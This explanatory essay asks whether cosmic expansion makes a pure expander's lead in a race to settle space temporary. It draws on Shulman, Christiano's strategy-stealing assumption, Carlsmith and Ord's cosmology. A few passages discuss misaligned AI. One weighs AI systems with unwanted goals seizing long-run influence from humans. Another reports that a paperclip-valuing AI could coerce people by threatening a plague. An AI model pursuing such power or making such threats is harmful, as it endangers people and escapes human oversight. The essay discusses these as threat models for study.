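# Does a bounded reachable universe make the advantage of pure expanders temporary?

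## What is a pure expander, and why might it win?

A pure expander is an agent that values expansion for its own sake and never spends resources on anything else. An agent can be anything that pursues goals, from a single machine to a whole civilisation. People who write about the far future discuss pure expanders because settling space looks like a race, and a competitor that spends nothing on comfort, art or happiness might win it. The universe would then belong to agents that hardly anyone wanted to inherit it, even if most of those who started the race had better aims.

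Carl Shulman turned the problem into a thought experiment in 2012. Two advanced civilisations near each other start sending out colonising probes at about the same time, and nobody else lives in the part of the universe they can reach. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into homes for great numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and their colonies hold little welfare, or more misery than happiness. If the Locusts are bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians can do little about it. But an even split of the reachable galaxies, with nothing wasted, could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

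Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can expand like Locusts first and make happy lives afterwards. They send probes at close to top speed, build more probes on arrival and send those on, until they reach the most distant galaxies that anyone can get to. The probes carry the instruction to start making happy lives at that point as a little extra data, and Shulman thinks the delay this causes is negligible. The argument depends on there being a limit to how far anyone can go. If unclaimed matter went on for ever in every direction, the tiniest difference in speed would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one and take virtually all the rest. But cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so Shulman thinks the race stops long before such a difference matters.

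A patient agent has some goal other than growth and cares little or not at all about when it achieves that goal, so it can put off spending. The growth phase is the period in which agents can still reach and take unclaimed resources. It ends at saturation, when every resource is either owned or out of reach. Conversion means turning accumulated resources into whatever the agent values, which for the Eudaimonians is happy lives. Shulman claims that a patient agent can match a pure expander through the growth phase and convert after saturation.

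### Why growth would select for expanders

The case for expecting expanders to win is a selection argument. Agents differ in what they want, and those that grow faster come to hold more. An agent can't put the resources it uses for other things into growth, so an agent with other interests grows more slowly than one with none. Given enough time, agents with no other interests hold nearly everything, even if nobody planned or wanted that result.

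Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a future in which agents that want the resources of space for anything besides copying themselves gradually lose out to agents that use them only for copying. The rise of agriculture is the historical parallel. Farming produced more food per unit of land than foraging, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and most of them would probably not have chosen this. Assadi also points out that competition can change what the competitors want. Even if people later get a chance to stop and choose, competition will already have altered their values. This is a problem for Shulman's Eudaimonians, who must keep their original values until they reach the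 last galaxy.

The strength of the selection argument depends on how long growth continues. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. The expander reinvests everything and grows at rate *g*. The other agent spends a fraction *s* of its income on things it enjoys and grows at (1 − *s*)*g*. After time *T*, the expander holds e^(*sgT*) times as much as the other agent. If *g* is 2 per cent a year and *s* is a tenth, this ratio is about 7 after a thousand years and about 485 million after ten thousand.

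Settlement of space would not compound this smoothly, but the outcome would still depend on how much the rival spends along the way (*s*) and how long growth goes on (*T*). Shulman replies that a finite reachable universe limits *T*, and that a patient agent brings *s* close to zero by postponing its spending. If *s* is close enough to zero, the ratio stays near one for any *T* that the universe allows.

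An early commenter accepted Shulman's argument only for agents that hold a large part of the frontier (the moving outer edge of settlement) from the start and then compete as aggressively as everyone else, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

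Shulman's reply is an instance of a more general claim that Paul Christiano (2019) named in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Christiano, who works on AI safety, originally applied it to a world in which humans control most resources and AI systems with unwanted goals control the rest. The assumption is that whatever strategy those systems use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one to capture about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory, where a player reasons that a strategy the opponent could use, or one equally good, is open to both of them.

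Christiano introduced the assumption as the premise behind an argument in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor considers a game in which each player picks an action and then receives a share of a fixed total, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose that 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one. Each of the 99 can pick an action the same way the outsider does, independently of the others. Since the rules treat everyone alike, each player then expects a hundredth of the total, so the coalition expects ninety-nine hundredths. In general, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the total if it knows how the other side chooses its actions.

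The guarantee protects only majorities, and Taylor proves that in some games a majority can leave everyone else with next to nothing. The guarantee also rises in steps as a coalition grows, rather than smoothly. A commenter showed that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half. Taylor adds that in the real world the best move depends on where an agent is. A coalition therefore has to copy a method for turning its own situation into a plan for gathering resources, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from a rival's behaviour.

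The theorem's most serious limit for a race across space is that the game keeps total resources fixed, so no player can burn any of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a contest in which one side destroys matter to move faster.

Where burning is not an issue, the assumption looks plausible for agents with very different aims. Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, illustrates it with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need matter, energy and some protection against rivals, so both get these by whatever means work best, including fighting and striking deals. They act alike until the end, when the utilitarian builds whatever holds the most happiness and the paperclip maximiser builds paperclips.

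Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason from, though he does not think it is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. One concerns patience. If AI systems with 1 per cent of the world's resources put everything into long-run influence, while the humans with the other 99 per cent put in only a tenth, the AI systems might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. They would gain this share without a better strategy, because the humans spend most of their resources on something else, which is the *s* of the formula above. Another is recklessness, since an agent that does not mind if the world is destroyed can try risky methods that a more careful agent has to avoid.

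### Why pure expanders may be an exception

Carlsmith argues that some goals violate the assumption because of their content, and that locust-like goals are the most worrying of these. The argument depends on a distinction between two situations that people often confuse.

In an ordinary arms race, both sides build weapons even though each would prefer that both had smaller arsenals and more money for other things. A race to colonise space can have the same form, with every party wasting resources to stay ahead when all of them would rather go slower. Such races leave everyone worse off, so everyone has a reason to sign an agreement to limit them. Reaching one may be very hard, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations would find ways to make binding commitments.

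A pure expander in the race might arrive in a new galaxy and find that burning all of it, very inefficiently, would let it reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A utilitarian would be appalled at the waste, and so would a paperclip maximiser, which would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips. Those two could agree not to burn galaxies, but the expander has no reason to join them. In Carlsmith's telling, it replies, "No, sorry, this is what I like." It would be just as willing to spend the galaxy on weapons if holding territory turned out to need a lot of them. In a later interview for Forethought's podcast, Carlsmith says that everyone else must either lose territory by refusing to burn resources or destroy what they wanted the territory for, so those who mind the waste bargain from a weaker position.

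The argument fits some expanders better than others. If an expander cares only about how much territory it finally holds, a treaty that divided the galaxies in advance would give it as much as the race would, and its rivals could get it to slow down by offering a few extra galaxies. An expander that values speed or consumption for its own sake would not accept such a bargain. Carlsmith's locusts are like this, since they want to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Shulman's Locusts come close because they want to expand as quickly as they can, but an agent can value expansion without valuing the consumption of resources.

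It is also unclear whether burning a galaxy's resources would make an expander meaningfully faster. Carlsmith says that this depends on the physics of space colonisation and claims no expertise in it. If probes need few resources to reach their top speed, and whoever gets to a galaxy first needs few to hold it, then being willing to waste resources gives an expander very little advantage.

Carlsmith also concedes that the locust example is slightly unfair. The claim that no value system has an edge over good values is very strong, and a critic who can pick any opponent will find a counterexample. Locusts are an edge case, and real competition might never produce them. But selection doesn't have to produce them in one step. An agent that comes to value power or growth a little for its own sake may gain a small advantage, which creates pressure in that direction long before any agent resembles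 a locust. Agents also can't be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and one strategy can beat a second that beats a third that beats the first.

The usual remedy is to stop such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. Christiano thinks that in practice a large majority could stop a minority from doing harm without copying anything. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would need such limits but finds them frightening, because they might extend to controlling who may reproduce, settle space or develop new technology.

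The dispute bears on the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, while selection concerns which of them last. If only agents that value expansion for its own sake survive, almost every goal is still possible, but few persist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak version, on which each pairing is compatible in some environment. A universe that eliminated everyone except expanders would count against the strong version but not the weak one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the thesis differently, arguing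 that evolved intelligence comes with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and that a clean separation of the two is unrealistic. The selection argument is compatible with separating intelligence from values, and Shulman's reply requires it, because a patient agent can copy an expander only if skill at expanding does not depend on valuing expansion for its own sake.

### What "advantage" can mean

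An expander might spread faster than its rivals, hold a larger share of resources at saturation, or achieve more by its own standard. It can have one of these advantages without the others, and whether its advantage is temporary depends on which one is meant.

If growth ends, the advantage of a faster frontier ends too, because no frontier is left at saturation. But an expander that holds 60 of every 100 galaxies when growth stops keeps them until somebody takes them away. A temporary lead in speed can therefore produce a permanent lead in territory, and anyone who calls the expander's advantage temporary has to show that the territorial lead is small or matters less than it seems to.

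A lead in territory might matter less because expansion uses up resources. Suppose the expander takes 60 galaxies out of 100 and burns half the matter in them to get there, while a patient rival takes 40 and burns a quarter. Each has the equivalent of 30 galaxies left. By its own standard, the expander has got 60 per cent of what it could have had without a rival. The patient agent can achieve at most 30 per cent of what it could have done with the whole region and no reason to hurry, and less if conversion wastes some of the remaining matter.

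Those two percentages can't be compared, because they measure success at different things and have no common unit. At saturation the pure expander has finished, because it has no further use for its holdings, while the patient agent has only begun to use its own. The patient agent therefore makes progress toward its goal after growth stops, however badly it did before. But even if it converts its holdings perfectly, it gets no more than they can yield, so this progress means little if it holds only a thousandth of the galaxies. This is why Shulman's case depends so heavily on the patient agent keeping pace during the race.

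### What the argument requires

Suppose patient agents are in the race from the start, with a fair share of the resources. Six more conditions must hold for them to do well in it. Some can be partly met, as when an agent loses a tenth of its resources along the way but keeps the rest, while others are closer to all or nothing.

1. Growth ends. There has to be a last reachable resource, and the race has to get there before small differences in speed add up to large ones.
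2. The goal is cheap to carry. Storing it, guarding it against copying errors and making sure that each new generation of probes still shares it must hardly slow the agent down.
3. The agent waits. It has to go on reinvesting for as long as its rivals do, possibly for billions of years, without spending early and without coming to love growth for its own sake.
4. Enough is left. If staying level with an expander means burning most of what one captures, the patient agent arrives at saturation with a great deal of territory and little to use.
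5. It converts well. Matter that the agent has arranged for launching probes and holding ground has to become whatever the agent wanted in the first place, without too much loss on the way.
6. It can hold what it has. Once the last unclaimed galaxy is gone, a pure expander that still wants to expand has only its neighbours' galaxies to expand into.

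## Does the growth phase end?

Shulman's argument depends on there being a last reachable galaxy, and under the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, there is one. Space is expanding, so galaxies that gravity does not hold together move apart, and more distant ones recede faster. The expansion has been speeding up for about 6 billion years. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills empty space and makes up about 69 per cent of all energy in the universe. In ΛCDM, the density of dark energy never changes. If that is right, the largest distances in the universe will eventually double every 12 billion years.

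Gravity binds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies into the Local Group, which will not grow as space expands. Other bound groups will also stay together while the distances between groups increase.

### Why expansion limits travel

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how far anyone could travel. He measures this in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, *a*(*t*), which is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. Two groups of galaxies that drift apart only because space is expanding stay the same comoving distance apart, so the galaxies work as a fixed grid for measuring a traveller's progress.

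Light crosses this grid more and more slowly. It always passes nearby objects at the same speed, but each square of the grid keeps getting wider. In a year at time *t*, light covers 1/*a*(*t*) light years of comoving distance, and the total it can ever cover from now on is

*D* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from today to the infinite future.

If *a* doubles every 12 billion years, light covers half as much of the grid in each 12-billion-year stretch as it did in the one before. The total distance it can cover is therefore finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2. That total is 12 billion divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Ord's figure for today is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a higher percentage rate than it will later.

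A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord calls it the affectable universe, because nothing anyone does on Earth from now on can affect anything outside it. It holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Astronomers can see the other galaxies only because their light left them long ago, when they were much closer.

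Most of the travelling would be over fairly early. A signal that left today would reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. New stars will still be forming then. After about 150 billion years (two earlier estimates were 100 billion and 175 billion), even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbour. Other bound groups will lose contact with their neighbours at around the same time. Ord therefore divides cosmic history into an era of connection, in which billions of galaxies are within reach, and an era of isolation, in which each group is alone and out of range of attack.

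The affectable universe shrinks slowly while a civilisation waits to set out. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. A delay of a million years puts about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent, a billion years about 20 per cent and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. A civilisation that waited the full 150 billion years could reach only the Local Group's 55 galaxies.

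The same geometry makes it impossible to run the whole project from one place. A probe that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never return or send a signal home. Seven-eighths of the affectable volume lies beyond that distance. Nobody at the centre could learn that the last galaxy had been claimed and then tell the settlers to start conversion, so the settlers of each region would have to work out for themselves when growth had ended.

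### How speed changes the bound

Spacecraft will be slower than light. A craft that averages a fraction *f* of light speed covers *f* times as much comoving distance as light does, so the region it can reach has *f*³ times the volume. At half of light speed, it can reach an eighth of the affectable universe, and at a tenth, it can reach a thousandth, or about 20 million galaxies instead of 20 billion.

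Extra speed therefore adds proportionally much more to the reach of slow ships than of fast ones. Going from 10 to 11 per cent of light speed enlarges the reachable universe by a third, while going from 98 to 99 per cent adds about 3 per cent. Speed hardly affects the timetable, because a slower craft takes just as long to reach half of its smaller territory.

These figures assume that the craft keeps its speed up, but expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a probe launched at half of light speed gets about 4 billion light years if it only coasts, and about 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. The longer range opens up more than six times the volume. At 80 per cent of light speed, the stops add 60 per cent to the distance. Sandberg thinks the resources needed are modest, since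 each stop has to relaunch only one probe, or a few in case some fail. One advantage of coasting is that expansion slows the craft before arrival, so it needs less braking.

If a civilisation's craft travel at less than about 2 per cent of light speed, its reach depends on how nearby galaxies are arranged, and it would lose contact with neighbouring groups after about 80 billion years instead of 150 billion. A craft needs about 0.2 per cent of light speed to escape the Milky Way from Earth's position. A civilisation that could never build craft that fast might reach saturation inside a single galaxy.

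### Growth without new territory

After saturation, an agent could still get more out of what it owns. If this growth never ended, agents that reinvested everything might keep pulling ahead inside fixed borders, and the selection argument would still apply.

A given mass contains a limited amount of energy. Stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Dropping matter into a black hole through the hot disc that forms around it releases 5.7 per cent, and no process could release more than 100 per cent. The supply of matter is limited too, and about 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Stars will turn less than 0.001 per cent of all mass into light, so an agent that could turn every kind of matter completely into energy would get roughly 100,000 times as much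 as one that only collected starlight.

Exponential growth would use up that room for improvement quickly. At one part in a million per year, a rate too slow to notice in a lifetime, a 100,000-fold improvement takes less than 12 million years, while settling half of the reachable galaxies takes 30 billion years. Improvements in energy use would probably reach their limit in each galaxy long before the frontier stopped moving, and at saturation only the most recently settled places would have much left to gain. Territory also offers far more growth than improvements in energy use do. Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and that of all the stars in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, a difference of 20 orders of magnitude.

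Dark energy could be an exception. Its density stays the same as space expands, so the total amount keeps growing. Ord points out that if anyone could extract usable energy from it, the supply would far exceed every other source, but doesn't suggest how.

The amount of computing an agent can do with a given amount of energy is also limited. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, proportional to the temperature. The universe is cooling, so an agent that waited could do far more computing with the same energy. But the cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, because the cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation that never fades. Practical limits may come sooner, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably near that temperature. The universe also cools at the same rate for everyone,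 so an agent can't get ahead of its rivals by reinvesting more.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way round limits like these, in which a civilisation would use a finite store of energy to perform an infinite amount of computation. Ord argues that accelerating expansion rules this out. Such schemes need structures that grow without limit, and in a universe with constant dark energy, anything that drifts more than 17.3 billion light years from home can never return.

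It is harder to show that knowledge has a limit. Sandberg assumes technological maturity, meaning that civilisations can do anything that already happens in nature, including turning mass freely into energy. Carlsmith says that people who think about the far future usually expect technology to approach a maximum and new discoveries to peter out, but that it is unclear whether this is true. An agent with limited energy and computing would not necessarily run out of better ideas for using them. The Eudaimonians might keep finding ways to make happier lives from the same star for as long as it lasted.

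Growth from better technique doesn't obviously favour a pure expander. Once all the reachable territory has been claimed, an expander with a better engine or probe gains no more of it unless it can use the improvement to take territory from others. A patient agent benefits from every improvement in turning resources into what it values. So further technical progress prolongs the expander's advantage only if it makes conquest easier.

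### If dark energy is not constant

Ord assumes in all his figures for the affectable universe that dark energy stays constant, but it may not. Cosmologists describe the alternatives with *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant.

For *w* between −1 and −1/3, the expansion accelerates but never becomes exponential. Once energy with a fixed *w* dominates, the scale factor grows as *t*^*p*, where *p* = 2/(3(1 + *w*)). The total comoving distance that light can cover is then the integral of 1/*t*^*p*, which is finite only if *p* is greater than 1, and so only if *w* is below −1/3. For *w* between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is therefore larger than under ΛCDM but still finite, so growth ends.

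For *w* above −1/3, the limit disappears. Light and fast spacecraft can both pass any number of galaxies if they travel long enough. This looks like the case that worried Shulman, in which the slightly faster civilisation eventually takes nearly everything. Ord gives two reasons to think that each civilisation might still end up with a finite amount.

The growth phase could end because matter decays. Many physicists suspect that most matter will fall apart after a very long but finite time. A probe that arrived later than that would find a few electrons, positrons and weak photons enormous distances apart, and gathering them might take more energy than they contained. Other civilisations could also end the growth phase. If there is any chance of a civilisation arising on a given planet, an infinite universe will contain infinitely many civilisations, and each would expand until it ran into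 others on every side.

Infinitely many civilisations could in principle divide infinite resources so that each got an infinite share. This resembles Hilbert's Hotel, a full hotel with infinitely many rooms that makes space for new guests by moving everyone to a higher-numbered room. But such schemes need an agreed starting point for the numbering, and the universe seems to have no centre to count from. Civilisations also could not send instructions faster than light.

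These arguments imply that the parcels are finite, but they could still be large. Decay might take so long that slight differences in speed add up, which would be bad for a patient agent with a slightly faster neighbour. Borders with other civilisations would help the patient agent only if they were close enough. An unbounded universe might also make Dyson's scheme workable again, because each civilisation could spread into an ever larger region of empty space without losing contact with its own parts. Territory containing useful resources would run out, but computation might go on for ever.

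If *w* stayed below −1, growth would end in a Big Rip. The expansion would accelerate until it pulled apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms, and distances would become infinite at a finite time in the future. The pure expander's advantage would be temporary because everything would be destroyed, and an agent that had put off conversion for too long would get nothing. Ord remarks that strategies in such a universe might have to be much less patient.

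### What the new measurements imply

Since 2025 there has been serious evidence that dark energy is changing. It comes largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping the positions and distances of almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart. Astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding at different times in the past by measuring how large that distance appears at each time.

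The evidence comes from comparing two models, one with a constant *w* of −1 and one in which *w* changes steadily as space grows. Physicists express how strongly the data favour one model over the other in standard deviations, or σ, and usually want 5σ before announcing a discovery. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, March 2025) reported a 3.1σ preference for changing dark energy after combining DESI's map with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding exploding stars gave a preference of 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue, according to the summary in *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

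The newest DESI analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), slightly weakens the case that dark energy changes over time. It adds a more precise measurement from hydrogen gas between the galaxies, which absorbs some of the light from very distant objects. Combining DESI's data with the microwave background now gives a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy, and adding exploding stars raises it to 3.2σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result at least that strong about once in 700 tries. Astronomers have also reanalysed the catalogues of exploding stars, which now agree better than they did in 2025, and the result ranges only from 3.0σ to 3.5σ depending on the catalogue.

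Like the DESI results, other evidence suggests that dark energy may be changing. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas supports this idea. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit ΛCDM either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Cosmologists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, interviewed two of them. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is very convinced by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke.

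Adame and colleagues' best estimate of *w* today, using all three kinds of data, is about −0.82. If that is right, the expansion is still accelerating, because *w* is well below −1/3. If *w* stayed at −0.82 for ever, the distance integral would give a reachable radius of about 23 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion, and roughly 2.7 times as many galaxies would be reachable. Growth would last longer, but it would still end.

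But the same data suggest that *w* has risen from below −1 in the distant past to above −1 more recently, which is the opposite of what a Big Rip requires. The model in which *w* changes steadily has a second number for the rate of change. If we extrapolate this model using the best estimates of both numbers, the acceleration stops in about 9 billion years, matter becomes dominant and the horizon disappears. Galaxies that are out of reach under ΛCDM would then be reachable by anyone who travelled for long enough.

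There is little reason to trust that forecast. Cosmologists chose the model because it describes the past simply, and it isn't based on a physical theory that predicts what dark energy will do next. *w* could level off, turn back towards −1 or keep rising. The horizon depends on the whole future of the expansion, and we can only observe the past. Even a 5σ discovery that dark energy has changed would therefore not settle the size of the reachable universe. It would show that ΛCDM is wrong, which would remove the main reason for confidence in the figure of 16.5 billion light years.

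Schilling also mentions the remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the expansion reverses and everything falls back together. This would require dark energy to start pulling instead of pushing, because fading alone would not reverse the expansion of a universe as flat as ours appears to be. A crunch would bring every galaxy back within range and then destroy them all, so it would put a deadline on conversion, much as a Big Rip would.

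### Meeting other civilisations

Growth could also end at a border with another civilisation. If other civilisations are expanding too, the unclaimed galaxies between them will run out long before any of them gets near the horizon.

How soon this happens depends on how common such civilisations are. Sandberg treats them as points scattered at random through space, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.55 times the density to the power −1/3. Civilisations a thousand times rarer would therefore be only ten times farther apart. With Ord's figure for the density of galaxies, the nearest neighbour would be about 570 million light years away if there were one expanding civilisation per million galaxies, and about 5.7 billion light years away if there were one per billion.

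Sandberg concludes that most of what a civilisation can claim lies at around this typical spacing, because there is little territory much closer in and others will probably have taken whatever is much farther out. This assumes that nobody can profitably seize a galaxy that already has an owner. If civilisations are rare enough, the spacing exceeds the horizon, and a civilisation no longer needs to worry about others claiming territory first.

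A civilisation can face competition even if there are no others within its affectable universe. Another civilisation starting today could be up to 33 billion light years away, twice the affectable radius, and still reach some of the same galaxies. A sphere with that radius has eight times the volume of the affectable universe and holds about 160 billion galaxies. But a neighbour near the sphere's edge could compete only for a thin slice of territory.

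A border might arrive with little warning, because light from an expanding civilisation has only a small head start on its ships. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, nobody on Earth could see the civilisation until it had covered half the distance. If they travel at close to the speed of light, the ships would arrive almost as soon as they became visible. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could hide by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until light from it could no longer reach anyone outside.

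The fact that humans exist is some evidence that neighbours are not very close, because if fast-expanding civilisations were common, one of them would probably have taken the Earth's surroundings before humans evolved. Carlsmith goes further and doubts that we will meet anyone. Asked about the danger of competitive aliens, Carlsmith replied that people are too confident about running into them, often because they have read about "grabby aliens", a model in which civilisations that expand fast and visibly come to fill much of the universe. Carlsmith thinks the most natural explanation for seeing no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely big, and that it would be no surprise if nobody else were within reach.

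Carlsmith offers this as a guess and prefers it mainly because the reasoning is simpler. The absence of visible aliens is weaker evidence against their existence than it seems, because a fast-expanding civilisation would come into view late. How common other civilisations are greatly affects how long a patient agent must keep pace with its rivals at home. If there were one civilisation per million galaxies, all starting now and spreading at close to light speed, the first borders would form after about 300 million years. If there were no others, the agent would have to keep pace for tens of billions of years.

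## How much does it cost to carry a goal through the growth phase?

A patient agent's probes must carry instructions for what to do when growth is over, and storing them adds mass.

Shulman tried to estimate how much this would slow a probe. A self-copying probe needs an AI to run it, maps of the sky and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes. Shulman guesses that instructions for later would add about a billionth to this, or one gigabyte per exabyte, which is enough for the text of about a thousand long books. The data store is itself small compared with the engines, the factory equipment and the shielding, so the extra data might slow the probe by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts took to cover 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four days' travel.

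The goal could take more data to specify than that. An early commenter on Shulman's post thought that rich, happy lives would probably be more complex to specify than matter engineered purely for pleasure. If the instructions filled a terabyte instead of a gigabyte, the same reasoning would give a slowdown of one part in a billion. Even a slowdown that small would add up over a long expansion.

### How small the handicap has to be

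Two simple models, neither of them from the published literature, give very different answers.

In the first, each agent starts with one star and grows exponentially without getting in the other's way. The affectable universe contains about 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range, and reaching that number takes about 73 doublings. If the patient agent's growth rate is lower by a fraction ε, it holds *N*^(1 − ε) stars when the expander holds *N*. With *N* at 10²², a 1 per cent handicap leaves the patient agent with 60 per cent as many stars as the expander. A handicap of about 1.4 per cent leaves it with half as many, and a 10 per cent handicap leaves it with 0.6 per cent as many.

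This result depends only on the number of doublings, not on the growth rate or the number of years. An agent that spent a tenth of its income would fall behind by a factor of about 160 over the 73 available doublings, whereas it would fall behind without limit if growth never ended. Ord's uncertainty about the number of stars hardly matters either, since ten times as many stars would lower the 60 per cent only to 59.

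The first model leaves out blocking, but in a real race whoever arrives first may shut the other out, and distance limits how fast anyone can spread. So in the second model, two civilisations start at the same time, *D* light years apart, and spread in every direction. One is slower by a small fraction ε, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it permanently.

The slower civilisation ends up with a sphere of radius about *D*/(2ε). On the side facing its rival, it gets about half the gap between them. On the far side, it starts with a lead of *D* light years, and the rival gains only ε light years per light year travelled. The rival therefore catches up after about *D*/ε light years, which is roughly the diameter of the sphere. Cosmic expansion doesn't change the result if distances are comoving and each side keeps to a constant fraction of light speed, because it slows both sides in the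 same proportion.

For civilisations that start 10 light years apart and travel at close to light speed, the sphere compares with the horizon of 16.5 billion light years as follows.

| Handicap (ε) | Radius of the slower civilisation's sphere | Its share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 5 trillion light years | 49.9% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 billion light years | about 3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 million light years | about 1 part in 36 billion |

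With a handicap of a trillionth, Shulman's figure, the slower civilisation's sphere is so much larger than the horizon that its border is nearly flat, and it loses about a thousandth of its half. With a handicap of a billionth, the faster civilisation surrounds it well inside the horizon, and the slower one gets about 560 million galaxies instead of 10 billion. With a millionth, its sphere would contain about half a galaxy at the average density. A handicap of 1 per cent, tolerable in the first model, would confine it to within about a thousand light years of home.

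So a bound on growth protects an agent only if its handicap is small, and how small depends on how close together the rivals start. If they start 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, the slower one can be up to about 1 part in 7,000 slower without being surrounded within the horizon. If they start on the same planet, *D* is almost zero and even a handicap of a trillionth is too much. But a small head start would make up for it. With that handicap, a civilisation that launched a week early would keep its lead for 19 billion light years, which is past the horizon.

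The second model also leaves out chance, so it overstates the effect of very small handicaps. Shulman expects a handicap of a trillionth to be swamped by random variation in the distances between stars, meteorite damage and supernova radiation. Suppose a probe makes 1,000 stops on the way to a galaxy 10 billion light years away, and each stop takes about a year more or less than planned. Arrival times would vary by around 30 years, while a handicap of a billionth would delay arrival by only 10. The slower civilisation would therefore reach many galaxies first that the model assigns to its rival. Chance would not make up for a handicap of a millionth, which would delay arrival by 10,000 years.

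### What could make the handicap large

Data is probably the smallest burden a patient agent has to carry. Carlsmith and Christiano both list ways in which good values could burden an agent much more, although neither quantifies them.

Humans are fragile. Christiano notes that an AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people could not make the same threat in return. Machines also have weak points, because they depend on complex infrastructure. In a race between the stars, a ship that had to keep people alive would need air, food, living space and heavy shielding, which would slow it by far more than one part in a trillion. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

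A patient agent can keep its people at home and have its probes create more people after saturation. Christiano thinks storing humans and reviving them later would be workable, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary. But leaving people behind makes the goal harder to write down, because "do what this person wants" is a short instruction only while the person is there to ask. A probe that can never send a message home needs a written account of what the person wants, or a copy of the person.

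Moral constraints may also handicap an expander, since a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. The size of the handicap depends on the constraint. Honesty is a small handicap in a race between fleets that never meet. A rule against settling any star system that already has life would be a small handicap if life is rare and a large one if it is common. A rule against building probes that can suffer might exclude the best control software.

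Carlsmith worries that the most competitive way to grow might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent that copies such a strategy keeps pace with its rivals, but the harm it does while growing counts against whatever good it does later.

Commenters on Shulman's post argued about a case of this kind, in which the probes are sentient and experience something like starvation when they run out of energy. The reply was that probes consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, and that factories and weapons do little computation for their size. Even if all the control software suffered, a patient agent would later devote far more resources to happy lives. That answer works only if the agent keeps its goal long enough to create those lives.

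Taking time to reflect may set a civilisation back more than anything else its goal requires during the growth phase. Carlsmith notes that agents that think less before they act could gain an advantage, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. With no rivals, a civilisation could delay for even a million years and lose very little territory. But if a rival 10 light years away sends probes at almost light speed, a delay of little more than ten years means that they arrive before the slower civilisation has launched its own.

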